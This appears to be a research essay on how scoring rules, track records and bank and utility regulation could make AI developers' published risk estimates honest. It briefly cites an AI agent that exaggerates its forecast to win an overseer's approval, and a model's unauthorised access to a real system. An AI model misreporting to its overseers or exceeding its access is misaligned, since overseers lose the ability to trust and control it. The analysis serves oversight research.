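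Todd's comparison is less informative about risk ratings. Company leaders profit from predictions of rapid progress, and progress was rapid, so their interest happened to favour an accurate forecast. Their forecasts of danger have not been tested in a similar way. In the art market, auction houses' estimates tracked prices more closely than the neural network of Aubry and colleagues did, but the network could still predict some of the houses' errors. This suggests that a reader does best to start from an interested expert's figure and correct for known bias, which requires a record of past errors.

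Building such a record for AI would require numerical forecasts, definitions that stay fixed from one report to the next, and outcomes common enough to count. If developers estimated the probability of each event at 10% when it was really 20%, a researcher would need about 80 forecasts to have a good chance of detecting the bias. If they estimated it at 0.1% when it was really 0.2%, the researcher would need roughly 9,000. Five developers that each made four such forecasts three times a year would take about 150 years to produce that many.

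Smaller events, such as a failed safeguard or a model's unauthorised access to a real system, are more promising. But the number of recorded incidents depends on how hard the developer looks, so a developer that searches less can look safer. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth incident, which the company found while gathering records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. An auction house cannot improve its record by searching less, because it always knows the hammer price.

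The record would have to include models that a developer never releases, which resemble the unsold lots in auction data. If a company holds back its riskiest models, a record of only the released ones will make its judgement look better than it is. Researchers would also need an independent estimate based on what was known at the time, like the neural network's estimates for paintings. Outside reviews could eventually supply one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of Anthropic's February report, drew on five passages that the public version leaves out and on answers to more than two dozen questions. But reviewers with good access may still not be fully independent, since Anthropic could veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers a section from August.

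The most direct evidence of shading would be a developer's private estimates, the equivalent of the higher prices that Dublin estate agents quoted at viewings. Staff might have made confidential forecasts before the company chose its public wording, and researchers could check whether the published rating was regularly lower than those forecasts and whether the gap grew before a major release or a sale of shares.

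## Proper scoring rules and their limits for an interested forecaster

Private estimates could expose shading after the fact, while a proper scoring rule is meant to prevent it by charging forecasters more the further their forecasts are from what happens. A forecaster with no outside stake then does best by reporting honestly. An AI developer has a large outside stake, so the charge would have to be big enough to outweigh it, and someone would have to be able to collect it.

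### Why honesty is best without a stake

Let *r* be the reported probability of an event. The Brier score is the squared error, which is (1 − *r*)² if the event happens and *r*² if it does not, so a lower score is better. The logarithmic score is ln *r* if the event happens and ln(1 − *r*) if it does not, and a higher score is better. A forecaster who reports 20% gets a Brier score of 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 otherwise.

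For a forecaster who believes the probability is *p*, the expected Brier score is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*²
= (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared term is smallest when *r* = *p*, so an honest report gives the best expected score. The logarithmic score is also proper, but it treats small probabilities very differently. Suppose a forecaster believes a risk is 1% and reports 0.1%. The Brier score penalises this as much as a report of 50% from someone who believes 50.9%, because both are off by 0.9 percentage points. The logarithmic score penalises the first report nearly 90 times as much as the second.

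### Adding a stake

Suppose a developer gains *b*(1 − *r*) from its report, so that *b* is what it would gain by reporting a risk of zero instead of 100%. A regulator charges it *k* times the Brier score, much as some bank and utility regulators charge firms for inaccurate estimates. The developer's expected payoff is

*b*(1 − *r*) − *k*(*r* − *p*)² − *kp*(1 − *p*).

Setting the slope to zero gives −*b* − 2*k*(*r* − *p*) = 0, so the best report is

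*r* = *p* − *b*/(2*k*),

or zero if that figure is negative.

If *b* is $100m, each percentage point off the reported risk earns the developer $1m. The shading is one percentage point when *b*/(2*k*) = 0.01, which requires *k* = $5bn. A developer that believes the risk is 6% then reports 5%, but one that believes it is 1% reports zero. The stake could be much larger. If reporting one point less raised the value of a $500bn company by 1%, *b* would be $500bn and *k* would have to be $25 trillion.

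Developers with the same stake subtract the same amount from their estimates, so a reader who knows *b* and *k* can add it back. This correction fails for developers that report zero, because their actual estimates may be anywhere from zero to 1%. Most disagreement about catastrophic risks is over figures in that range.

The logarithmic score does better here because the shading it allows is roughly proportional to the risk. To stop a developer that believes the risk is 1% from reporting less than 0.9%, *k* must be $50bn under the Brier score but only about $0.9bn under the logarithmic score. If the event then happened, the developer would owe about $49bn under the Brier score and $4.2bn under the logarithmic score. Even the smaller sum may be hard to collect after a catastrophe.

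### A threshold for release

A regulator may care more about whether to allow a release than about the exact figure. Suppose it allows release if the reported risk is at most *t*, and release is worth *V* to the developer. A developer whose belief *p* is above *t* can report honestly and lose the release, or report *t* and accept an extra expected charge of *k*(*p* − *t*)². It reports *t* whenever *V* exceeds that charge.

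With a threshold of 1%, a release worth $100m and *k* at $5bn, any developer that believes the risk is below about 15.1% reports 1%. The charge that limited ordinary shading to one percentage point now allows shading of up to about 14 points, because the whole $100m depends on whether the report meets the threshold.

Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, prove that any approval rule that perfectly separates good cases from bad ones also gives some forecasters a reason to misreport. But they show that a decision-maker can allow for the misreporting by adjusting the approval threshold. In their example, an AI agent reports the chance that an action will succeed, and its overseer wants to approve actions with a true chance of at least 40%. Approval is worth 0.09 to the agent, measured in units of the Brier score. An agent whose true chance is exactly 40% is just willing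 to report 70%, because the exaggeration worsens its expected score by (0.7 − 0.4)² = 0.09. If the overseer sets the threshold at 70%, agents above 40% reach it, exaggerating where necessary, while those below 40% would lose more from exaggerating than they would gain from approval.

The same adjustment is hard to use for small risks. In the release example, the regulator would have to set the bar 14 percentage points below the 1% it wants, but no report can be below zero. A bar of zero would work only if *k* were at least $1 trillion. Under the logarithmic score, a workable bar always exists, because the penalty for an event grows without limit as the reported risk approaches zero. With *k* at $5bn, the bar would be about 0.05%, or 1 in 1,900. A developer that reported this figure would owe about $38bn if the event happened.

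Moving the approval threshold also requires the regulator to know what release is worth, and it leaves the published figure misleading, because developers that believe the risk is 1% would report 0.05%. Lovén and Tarkoma point out that this does not harm a decision-maker who only approves or rejects, but it harms anyone else who relies on the number. A public risk report has many such readers.

### Offsetting a known stake

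If the regulator knows the forecaster's stake, it can offset that stake in the payment. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor who plans to hold a ceremony in the park but will rent a banquet hall if rain is likely. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a kickback if the mayor rents it. The mayor can restore the incentive to be honest by paying the forecaster with a proper score and deducting the value of the kickback whenever the forecast leads to renting the hall. Boutilier proves that every proper rule for such a forecaster has this form.

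For an AI developer, the deduction would be a release fee equal to *V*. The developer would then gain nothing from approval and could do no better than report its real belief. But the regulator has to know *V* to set the fee, and the developer knows *V* better and has a reason to understate it. Boutilier shows that if the regulator knows each of the forecaster's stakes to within *δ*, the forecaster can gain at most 2*δ* by misreporting. Even a small gain can motivate a large misstatement. If release is worth $100m and the fee is $80m, the remaining $20m is enough to make a developer that believes the risk is 7% report 1%.

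A fee that takes the whole value of a release also discourages participation, because it leaves the developer no profit for building the model. The regulator could instead charge nothing and pay the developer *V* whenever it refuses a release, which offsets the stake equally well. But companies could then earn money by building models too dangerous to release. Boutilier advises asking experts whose stake is small, whose interests match the decision-maker's, or whom the decision-maker can compel to forecast. A developer's stake is clearly large and its interests may not match the regulator's, so the remaining option is to compel it to forecast.

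### Forecasts that change what happens

Most proofs about scoring rules assume that the forecast does not affect the outcome. A risk report can affect the outcome by changing whether a model is released or how careful people are with it.

Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, study an expert who recommends an action and forecasts its result. A Brier score would reward this expert for recommending the action whose result is easiest to predict. If one option has two equally likely outcomes and another is certain to turn out badly, the expert gets a better score by recommending the bad one. They prove that if a rule never distorts the recommendation, it can strictly reward honesty about only one aspect of the recommended action's result, which is its expected value to the decision-maker. Such a rule cannot strictly reward honesty about the probability of a particular outcome,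 such as a catastrophe.

All the scoring rules that avoid distortion amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the decision-maker's project. In AI risk, the decision-maker should act for the public, so shares in the developer are the wrong shares to use, because they pay when the company does well even if the public bears the risk. This strengthens the case for paying safety evaluators in cash, though cash alone gives them no stake in the public's welfare.

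A regulator also can't score a forecast about a release it refuses. Lovén and Tarkoma cite earlier work showing that a score remains strictly proper in such cases only if the decision-maker takes every available option with some probability. To meet this condition, the regulator would sometimes have to release, at random, a model that its developer had rated dangerous.

A forecast may also change the risk. Suppose the chance of a serious incident is 12% if the developer reports no risk, and each percentage point of reported risk lowers that chance by 0.2 points because customers take more care. A report of 10% would be exactly right. But the developer gets a better expected Brier score by reporting about 16%, which lowers the true chance to about 9%. The report is less accurate, but the outcome is easier to predict, and this improves the expected score by more than the inaccuracy worsens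 it.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that when a forecast influences its own outcome, the report with the best expected score is usually not the honest one. For yes-or-no events, they can design rules that bring the best-scoring report as close to the honest one as desired, provided the forecast's influence is limited. They prove that this is impossible with three or more outcomes. Sometimes no forecast can be right. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) describe a government that imposes social distancing only if forecasters think a surge of Covid-19 is likely, so forecasting a surge prevents it and forecasting no surge allows it.

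Boeken and colleagues suggest forecasting the outcome under each policy separately, as climate scientists do for different levels of pollution. An AI developer could give one probability of an incident if it releases a model with certain safeguards and another if it releases the model without them. Separating the forecasts makes a correct forecast possible, but ordinary proper scores may still fail to reward it because the forecaster can influence which policy applies.

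Other proposals change who checks the forecast. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to its model, such as a subpoena for documents that show what the expert believed, and constructs a simple class of rules that removes the reason to manipulate the outcome. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) analyses a contest in which one forecaster's gain is another's loss, so neither benefits from making the outcome easier to predict. In a contest between developers, each would still have a stake in its own release, and rivals would know less about an AI model than its maker does.

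### How people respond to scores

Even without an outside stake, people often fail to give the report that a proper score favours. The best evidence comes from *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022). The researchers told students the chance that a computer would pick a red urn rather than a blue one, then asked them to report it. They paid students with a chance to win $8, which depended on the squared error of the report. Truthful reporting gave the best chance of winning, and the researchers told all the students so.

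One group of 60 students saw exactly how each possible report would change their chance of winning. Of their reports, 41.5% were false, compared with 21.7% in a group that did not see the figures. Only 15% of the informed students told the truth every time, compared with half of the others. The informed group's false reports tended to move towards 50%.

The reason is probably that an honest report is only slightly more profitable than nearby reports. A student who knew the chance of red was 80% had an 84% chance of winning with an honest report and an 83% chance after reporting 70%. But if the urn turned out to be blue, reporting 70% raised the chance of winning from 36% to 51%. Many students seem to have liked this insurance, and some said so in a survey afterwards.

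Other versions of the experiment support this explanation. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning reduced false reports to 32.5%, which was not a significant improvement across all the questions. In another group, where students learned about the payments only from their results after each round, false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. When the researchers used an ordinary quadratic score, which is equivalent to the Brier score, explaining it raised false reports from 25.6% to 39.2%.

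Risk aversion does not seem to explain the false reports that Danz and colleagues found, since students' attitudes to risk did not predict them. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) shows that the quadratic score is not proper for a forecaster who dislikes risk, but the lottery payment should work for anyone who wants the best chance of winning.

Incentives can still help. Danz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which forecasters did best with proper scores, less well with improper ones, and worst with no incentive. More recent evidence is less favourable. In *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared incentive-compatible methods with plain questions online and found that, despite their theoretical benefits, the incentive-compatible methods did not always produce better data.

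The behavior of students playing for $8 is a poor guide to that of a company that can hire mathematicians. A developer is less likely to misunderstand the payments or to hedge towards 50%, which would exaggerate a small risk. But the scoring rule that tempted the students gives a company the same weak incentive to be accurate. Reporting a probability slightly different from what it believes barely lowers its expected score, so a modest outside stake is enough to make the misreport profitable.

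### Events too rare to score

Suppose the true risk of a catastrophe is 1% a year for each developer, and every developer reports 0.1%. The chance of seeing no catastrophe in *n* developer-years is 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% after about 300 developer-years, or 60 years for five developers. Even then, one catastrophe would not prove that the reports were too low, because a true risk of 0.1% would produce at least one in 300 developer-years about 26% of the time.

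Until a catastrophe happens, the shaded forecast gets the better score. With *k* at $5bn, the yearly charges would be:

| | Reports 0.1% | Reports 1% |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | $5,000 | $500,000 |
| Catastrophe | $4.99bn | $4.90bn |
| Expected charge if the true risk is 1% | $49.9m | $49.5m |

Honest reporting saves the developer about $400,000 a year on average, but only because it saves $90m in a rare year. A manager who expects to leave after five years has a 95% chance of leaving before such a year occurs. If the manager's bonus depends on the score, the shaded report will almost certainly bring the larger bonus.

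Honest reporting also stops saving the developer money if the developer cannot pay the charge. If a catastrophe would bankrupt the developer whatever it had reported, the charge affects it only in years without a catastrophe. The charge in those years is *kr*², so the developer pays least by reporting zero risk. Raising *k* does not help, because the developer still could not pay after a catastrophe. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, makes the same point about an employee who must estimate the chance that the firm will go bankrupt and who will be paid only if it survives. The employee does best to report no risk.

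### Rewarding answers that nobody can check

If a question will never be resolved, a scorer can compare the answers with one another. The best-known method is the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Prelec proposed in 2004. Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts how other people will answer it. Respondents earn more for answers that are more common than people predicted. *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013) gives the example of an answer chosen by half the respondents, which scores high if the average prediction was 25% and low if it was 75%.

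*On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) gives the formula. The information score for an answer is

ln(share who gave the answer / geometric mean of the predicted shares).

The geometric mean is an average that multiplies numbers instead of adding them. Respondents also receive a prediction score for how closely they predicted everyone's answers, which gives them a reason to predict carefully.

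The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose many reviewers examine a model that is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. Warning signs are visible to 80% of reviewers if it is dangerous and to 20% if it is safe. A reviewer who sees them believes there is an 80% chance that the model is dangerous, and so expects 68% of the others to answer "high risk". A reviewer who sees no warning signs expects only 32% to do so. If everyone is honest, the information scores are:

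| | Model is dangerous | Model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Answers "high risk" | 0.31 | −0.62 |
| Answers "low risk" | −0.62 | 0.31 |

A reviewer who sees warning signs can expect 0.13 from an honest answer and −0.43 from a false one, so honesty is the better choice even though nobody ever learns whether the model was dangerous.

The result depends on strong assumptions, which *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) lists. The group must be large, and its members must start with the same beliefs. No member can have a special kind of evidence, and the members' evidence must be independent once the truth is fixed. Even then, honesty is guaranteed to be a member's best strategy only if the others are honest too. A handful of developers who have inside knowledge and read one another's reports meets few of these conditions.

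According to *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), Prelec also noted that the reward for honesty shrinks towards zero in two situations. The first is when respondents already know how common each answer is, as they might after a published survey of experts. The second is when people give the same answer for different reasons. For example, two reviewers might both say "low risk", one because the model is weak and the other because its safeguards are strong.

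An outside stake can also outweigh the reward. In the example, a reviewer who would gain money worth more than 0.56 points by answering "low risk" would earn more by lying. Trout (2024) uses the method in a plan for government indemnities, set out in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*. Trout accepts that developers would gain by under-reporting and that most respondents must therefore be independent experts.

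Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms for unverifiable questions and concluded that the evidence is too sparse and weak to recommend them yet, mainly because respondents find them hard to understand. A simpler method, reciprocal scoring, has shown more promise. Karger and colleagues recruited 1,284 people online for ten forecasting tasks and paid some of them for matching the predictions of superforecasters. Lehmann reports that the people paid this way made significantly more accurate forecasts than those with no incentive for accuracy.

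But rewarding agreement can discourage people from using what only they know. Lehmann gives the example of someone who recognises an animal in a picture as an Iberian lynx. If the reward depends on matching other people's labels, the safer answer is "lynx". Similarly, a developer whose forecast has to match an outside panel's would do better to leave out a hidden flaw it knows about in its model, even though this is the kind of knowledge a regulator most wants from it.

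### Claims that events could test within months

Ordinary scoring works best for events that are common, happen soon and are easy to define. Some of the smaller claims behind a risk report could meet these conditions. It takes about 80 forecasts to show that a 10% estimate should have been 20%, and the five developers in the earlier example would make that many in only 16 months.

Incident counts are one candidate for scoring. A developer could state the probability that its models will gain unauthorised access to an outside system more than twice in the next six months. It would have to fix the search method and the number of transcripts searched in advance, so that it could not lower the count by searching less.

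Developers could also forecast when a model will cross a capability threshold, much as the European code of practice already requires for risk tiers. But a developer can delay the test or rewrite the threshold to make its forecast come true.

Test results are harder for a developer to manipulate if someone else chooses and runs the tests. Before handing over a model, the developer could forecast how many attempts to get past its safeguards will succeed. The regulator would not have to run every test because, as Lehmann notes, a proper score still works when there is only some chance of checking the answer. For example, the developer could forecast the results of 100 tests before the regulator picks five at random. The regulator could then multiply the charge on each by 20 to keep the expected charge the same as if it ran all 100.

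Ajeya Cotra, who worked on an investigation of an OpenAI incident for METR, thinks it is too early to talk about verifying companies' safety claims. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that claims about losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. Cotra also thinks no company's public claims cover all the important questions, so she wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Rival companies could then copy methods that work, independent scientists could form their own views, and readers could tell a demanding evaluator from a friendly one.

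Cotra's objection is serious for scoring, because a rating of "low" cannot be scored. But better evidence may not have to come before more precise claims. A very unsure developer can still state a probability, and defining the event exactly may reveal what evidence is missing. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asked AI companies to "quantify those beliefs where others can see and critique them". MIRI expects the numbers to look poorly justified, which would itself be useful to know.

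Events cannot test every precise claim. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* suggests that a company might have to argue that its total existential risk over its lifetime is below 0.25%. That is much clearer than "very low", but nobody could score it. By contrast, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* quotes OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. OpenAI could have said what result would show that a model could give that help.

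The table gives some invented examples of claims that a regulator could score:

| Vague claim | More precise version | How a developer could still game it |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment risk is "low" | There is a 10% chance that a search of 100 million transcripts, by a fixed method, will find a new case of unauthorised access by 30 June | Move risky work to systems that the search does not cover |
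| Models are "on the cusp" of helping novices | There is a 30% chance that novices with the model will complete a harmless laboratory task at twice the rate of those with only a search engine | Influence the choice of task |
| Safeguards are effective | There is a 20% chance that outside testers will get past them within 40 hours | Give the testers a better-protected version |

Scores on these claims would give some evidence of a developer's honesty and judgement, but they would not directly test its estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. A developer that knows which claims a regulator can score has a strong incentive to be accurate about those and to slant the rest in its own favour.

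The link would be closer if developers built their overall estimates from parts that outsiders could test. Two of the factors in Anthropic's August formula, for example, are the harm that misalignment would do and the share of that harm that safeguards would miss. Outside testers could take a forecast of how often the safeguards fail in staged attacks and check it within months, but they could not check an estimate of the harm from a catastrophe that has never happened. A developer could therefore give an accurate figure for the safeguards and shade only its estimate of harm.

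## Charging banks and utilities for inaccurate self-estimates

Large banks and energy networks give their regulators estimates that affect the firms' profits. Bank regulators use a bank's estimate of its trading risk to decide how much capital it must hold. Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, used a network company's spending forecast to help decide how much the company could recover from customers. In both cases the firm paid more, or earned less, if its estimate turned out to be wrong. Many of these firms still seem to have biased their estimates in their own favor, probably because the charge was small compared with the gain.

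### How a bank's own estimate sets its capital

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners and absorbs its losses. It usually costs more than borrowing, so banks prefer to hold less of it. The capital a bank needs for its trading depends on its value-at-risk, the daily loss its portfolio should exceed on only 1% of days. The bank calculates this figure with its own model. Regulators scale it to ten days, which makes it about 3.16 times as large, and normally require three times that amount in capital. A lower estimate therefore saves the bank money immediately.

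The Basel Committee's *Application guidance* sets out a backtest for bank supervisors worldwide to check these estimates. The bank counts its "exceptions", the days among the last 250 trading days on which it lost more than its value-at-risk. An accurate model produces 2.5 exceptions on average, and up to four have no consequence. For five to nine, the supervisor normally adds 0.4 to 0.85 to the multiplier of three, unless the bank can show that its model is sound. Ten or more raise the multiplier to four.

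Suppose a bank believes its value-at-risk is $63m but reports $50m. If its daily results follow a bell curve, it should expect about eight exceptions a year instead of 2.5. Eight exceptions raise the multiplier to 3.75.

| | Honest report | Shaded report | Shaded report after eight exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-at-risk | $63m | $50m | $50m |
| Multiplier | 3 | 3 | 3.75 |
| Required capital | $598m | $474m | $593m |

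The test detects this much shading well. An accurate model would produce eight or more exceptions only 0.4% of the time, and the shading bank has only about a 9% chance of staying at four or fewer. But the charge is weak because it raises the bank's capital requirement to roughly what an honest report would have required from the start. The Basel Committee chose the size of the increases on that basis. The bank keeps what it gained by holding too little capital in the meantime.

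The charge also gives a bank that has been caught underreporting a reason to continue. If it went back to reporting $63m, the higher multiplier would apply to the honest figure, and the bank would need $747m in capital until the old exceptions dropped out of the count. Underreporting by more could lower the requirement even further, because the multiplier stops at four. A bank that reported half its real value-at-risk would have about 31 exceptions a year but need only $398m. The main deterrent to such extreme underreporting is the supervisor's power to ban the bank's model.

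### Banks that were short of capital

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, examined 16 large American, Canadian and European banks between 2002 and 2013. An accurate model should produce 0.63 exceptions a quarter, and the banks averaged 0.54. But the average was 0.09 from 2002 to 2006 and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009. The banks overstated their risk in calm years and understated it during the financial crisis.

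That pattern could also arise without shading. Banks typically estimate risk from one to three years of past prices, so even an honest bank will underestimate it when markets suddenly become more volatile. To separate the two explanations, Begley and colleagues tested whether exceptions were more common at banks that had more to gain from a low estimate. They adjusted for each bank's usual number of exceptions and for conditions that affected all banks in the same quarter. When a bank's capital was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter. They estimate that this corresponds to understating value-at-risk by about 20%, much as in the example above. In the last quarter of 2008, just after Lehman Brothers collapsed, the same difference in capital was associated with 4.35 more exceptions.

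A bank unprepared for the crisis might lose capital and have a bad model without having shaded its estimates. Begley and colleagues therefore also compared banks just below and just above the point where the charge begins. Banks with two or three exceptions in the previous three quarters could still hope to avoid the charge, and they averaged 0.50 exceptions in the next quarter. Those with four to seven probably could not, and they averaged 2.48. One would expect this difference if the prospect of a charge discouraged shading only among banks that could still avoid it. However, exceptions cluster in turbulent periods, so a bank that has just had several is likely to have more anyway. The sample also contained only 24 cases in which a bank had between four and eight recent exceptions. Banks probably shaded their estimates when they were short of capital, but the amount is uncertain.

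*Banks' Next Top Model* (Sizova, 2021) looked at what banks did after their models performed badly. Each additional exception in the past year raised the chance that a bank would switch to a stricter model by only about three percentage points. The 19 banks in the sample reported 98 model changes between 2002 and 2016, most of which reduced required capital. Seven of the banks never faced a charge.

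### Rating borrowers without a fixed penalty

Under rules that took effect in Germany in 2007, large banks could use their own estimates of a borrower's chance of defaulting within a year to determine how much capital they had to hold against a loan. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) found that banks systematically understated this risk, especially where they had more to gain.

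Banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so two banks could lend to the same company in the same year when only one bank's estimate affected its capital requirement. Behn and colleagues found that the estimates that affected capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower than those that didn't yet. If a bank still outside the new system put a company's risk of default at 1%, a bank using the new system would typically put it between 0.71% and 0.78%.

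The errors were largest for the loans that banks rated safest. On average, banks estimated a 0.06% chance of default for these loans, but 0.53% of them defaulted. A small reduction in the estimate also saves the most capital on such loans. Across all the loans under the new system, the banks would have needed another €34.7bn of capital, or 76% more, if regulators had used actual default rates for the unsecured part.

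The banks seem to have known that these loans were riskier than they reported, because they charged higher interest on them than on loans still under the old system. Those rates are evidence of what the banks privately believed, like the prices that Dublin estate agents quoted at viewings. But the understatement came mainly from new loans, and the banks didn't cut their existing estimates when a loan moved to the new system. The winner's curse could explain part of the understatement, since the bank that most underestimates a borrower's risk tends to offer the best terms. Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud, but they think the higher interest rates make it unlikely that unconscious error explains the whole gap.

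American evidence comes from syndicated loans, which several banks share. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) compared different banks' estimates for the same loan and found that banks with less capital reported lower risk. An earlier version, *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014), found that the average default probabilities estimated by low-capital and high-capital banks differed by up to one percentage point. The low-capital banks' estimates also explained the loans' interest rates less well, so these banks may have left out some of what they knew. However, banks can disagree without skewing their estimates in their own favor. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) found that estimates varied widely among nine large American banks, but only a few banks set default probabilities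 systematically higher or lower than the rest.

Plosser and Santos note that regulators had set no specific penalty for a loan model that performed badly. Supervisors could demand changes, but a bad year did not automatically raise a bank's capital requirement, as it did for trading models.

### Limiting the benefit of a low estimate

Regulators responded mainly by restricting how much a bank could gain from its own estimates. As Behn and colleagues describe, the Basel III reforms set a minimum for the default probabilities that banks may use. They also limit how far a bank's models can reduce its total required capital below the amount set by standard formulas. If the minimum were 70% of that amount, a bank that needed €100m under the standard formulas would have to hold at least €70m, even if its own models produced a lower figure. In 2017 the European Central Bank also began reviewing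 banks' models, with more than 200 on-site inspections.

The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* requires tests of individual trading desks as well as the whole bank. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year, measured against its 1% loss estimate, must switch to a standard formula, so the threat of losing the model is now broader. The multiplier now starts at 1.5 and rises to 1.88 after eight exceptions. Eight exceptions still raise the requirement by about 25%, because the starting multiplier has halved along with the penalties, which Sizova describes as halved.

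### Rewarding an honest plan

Ofgem's scheme had a precedent in Soviet industry. Factory managers had earned bonuses for beating their production targets, so they had a reason to understate to planners how much they could produce. In *The New Soviet Incentive Model*, Weitzman (1976) analysed a reform that made the bonus depend on both the manager's target and the factory's performance against it.

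Suppose a manager earns two roubles for each unit in the target and one rouble for each unit above it, and loses three roubles for each unit below it. A manager who expects to produce 100 units would earn 200 roubles by choosing a target of 100. A target of 90 would earn 190, because the last ten units would bring in only one rouble each. A target of 110 would also earn 190, because the 30-rouble penalty for missing it would exceed the 20 roubles gained from the higher target.

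The scheme works for a single year. But a manager who honestly sets an ambitious target is worse off later if planners use it to demand more the next year. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and it may help explain why, according to lecture slides by Grigoriadis, the scheme did not work in practice.

Ofgem faced a similar problem with energy networks, which are monopolies. The regulator gave each company a spending allowance, and a company that spent less kept part of the saving. An inflated forecast was profitable if it led to a larger allowance. Ofgem addressed this with a menu called the Information Quality Incentive. A higher forecast brought a somewhat larger allowance but reduced the company's share of any savings and its upfront payment.

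The figures below come from a menu for transmission networks in Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018), where "totex" means total expenditure. They apply when Ofgem expects the work to cost £100m. The company bears the same share of any overspending as it keeps of any saving.

| | Forecasts £100m | Forecasts £110m | Forecasts £120m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowance | £100m | £102.5m | £105m |
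| Share of savings kept | 50% | 47.5% | 45% |
| Upfront payment | £2.50m | £1.19m | −£0.25m |
| Profit or loss if it spends £100m | £2.50m | £2.38m | £2.00m |
| Profit or loss if it spends £110m | −£2.50m | −£2.38m | −£2.50m |
| Profit or loss if it spends £120m | −£7.50m | −£7.13m | −£7.00m |

Whatever the company spends, it does best if its forecast was correct. But as with the Brier score, the penalty for a small exaggeration is very small. A company that expects to spend £100m loses only about £120,000 by forecasting £110m, and £500,000 by forecasting £120m.

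Ofgem was concerned that companies' forecasts could influence its own estimate, which would give the companies a reason to forecast too high. If each extra £1m in the forecast led Ofgem to raise its estimate by just £50,000, a company that expected to spend £100m would do best to forecast roughly £110m.

### Why Ofgem dropped the menu

By 2018 Ofgem could compare the forecasts with what companies expected to spend by the end of the period. The forecasts were too high in every sector, by 1% to 23% across the groups of companies Ofgem examined. The regulator could not tell how much of the gap was shading, because the scheme also rewarded companies for cutting costs. A company that forecast £100m honestly and then found a way to save £10m would look the same as one that forecast £100m while expecting to spend £90m.

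British Gas, whose energy supply business pays to use the networks, appealed against the way Ofgem had adjusted the menu's upfront payments for electricity distributors. The competition authority partly agreed, and its ruling reduced the distributors' revenue by about £105m in total, or less than 0.4%, according to *Electricity distribution*, by the consultancy Oxera.

Ofgem considered a stronger version of the menu. In its example, a gas network that forecast £105m and then spent £85m would have given up £2m compared with an accurate forecast, instead of £0.3m. Another option came from the water regulator, Ofwat, which let companies with lower forecasts keep more of their savings. That design encourages low forecasts rather than honest ones. In Ofgem's illustration, a company does at least as well by forecasting £80m as by forecasting any higher amount shown, whatever it later spends. Its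 main reason to forecast more is that the regulator might respond to a low figure by cutting its allowance.

A third option was to let companies keep a larger share of savings when Ofgem could estimate their costs independently, from past spending or from other companies. A company could then profit less from costs that only it could forecast. Ofgem dropped the menu and introduced a separate incentive for good business plans, but it still doesn't accept companies' figures. Oxera's *RIIO-3 Final Determinations* reports that Ofgem allowed 85% of the spending companies requested in its latest decisions, compared with 84% in the previous round. These cuts give companies a reason to exaggerate, since one that needs £100m and expects a 15% cut has to ask for about £118m. They don't prove that companies do exaggerate, because Ofgem may be too strict.

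### What an effective charge needs

A charge suits trading best, because trading produces an outcome every day and a bank cannot control market prices. A bank can still affect its results by changing its positions during the day, so the newer Basel rules also count the losses it would have made with fixed positions, and use the higher count. Ofgem had no such protection, because the companies chose how much to spend.

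Loan defaults are harder to use because they are rarer. Suppose a bank reports a default risk of 0.06% for each of 100 loans when the real risk is 0.53%. It still has about a 59% chance of seeing no defaults in a year. A regulator could find the error by combining data on thousands of loans, as Behn and colleagues did, but German supervisors assessed the models one at a time.

The charge must also leave a dishonest forecaster worse off than an honest one. The trading charge doesn't do this, but regulators could raise it considerably for banks with eight exceptions and still seldom punish an accurate bank in normal markets. If the multiplier rose to five, the bank in the example that shades its estimates would need $791m of capital instead of $593m. Some charges would still be unfair in a crisis, because sudden market swings can cause many exceptions at an honest bank within a few weeks.

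The best sign that a charge had any effect is that banks seem to have been careful while they could still avoid it. Trading estimates were also about right on average, while the German loan estimates, which carried no fixed penalty, were far too low. But trading and lending differ in many other ways, and none of these studies compares the same estimates with and without a charge.

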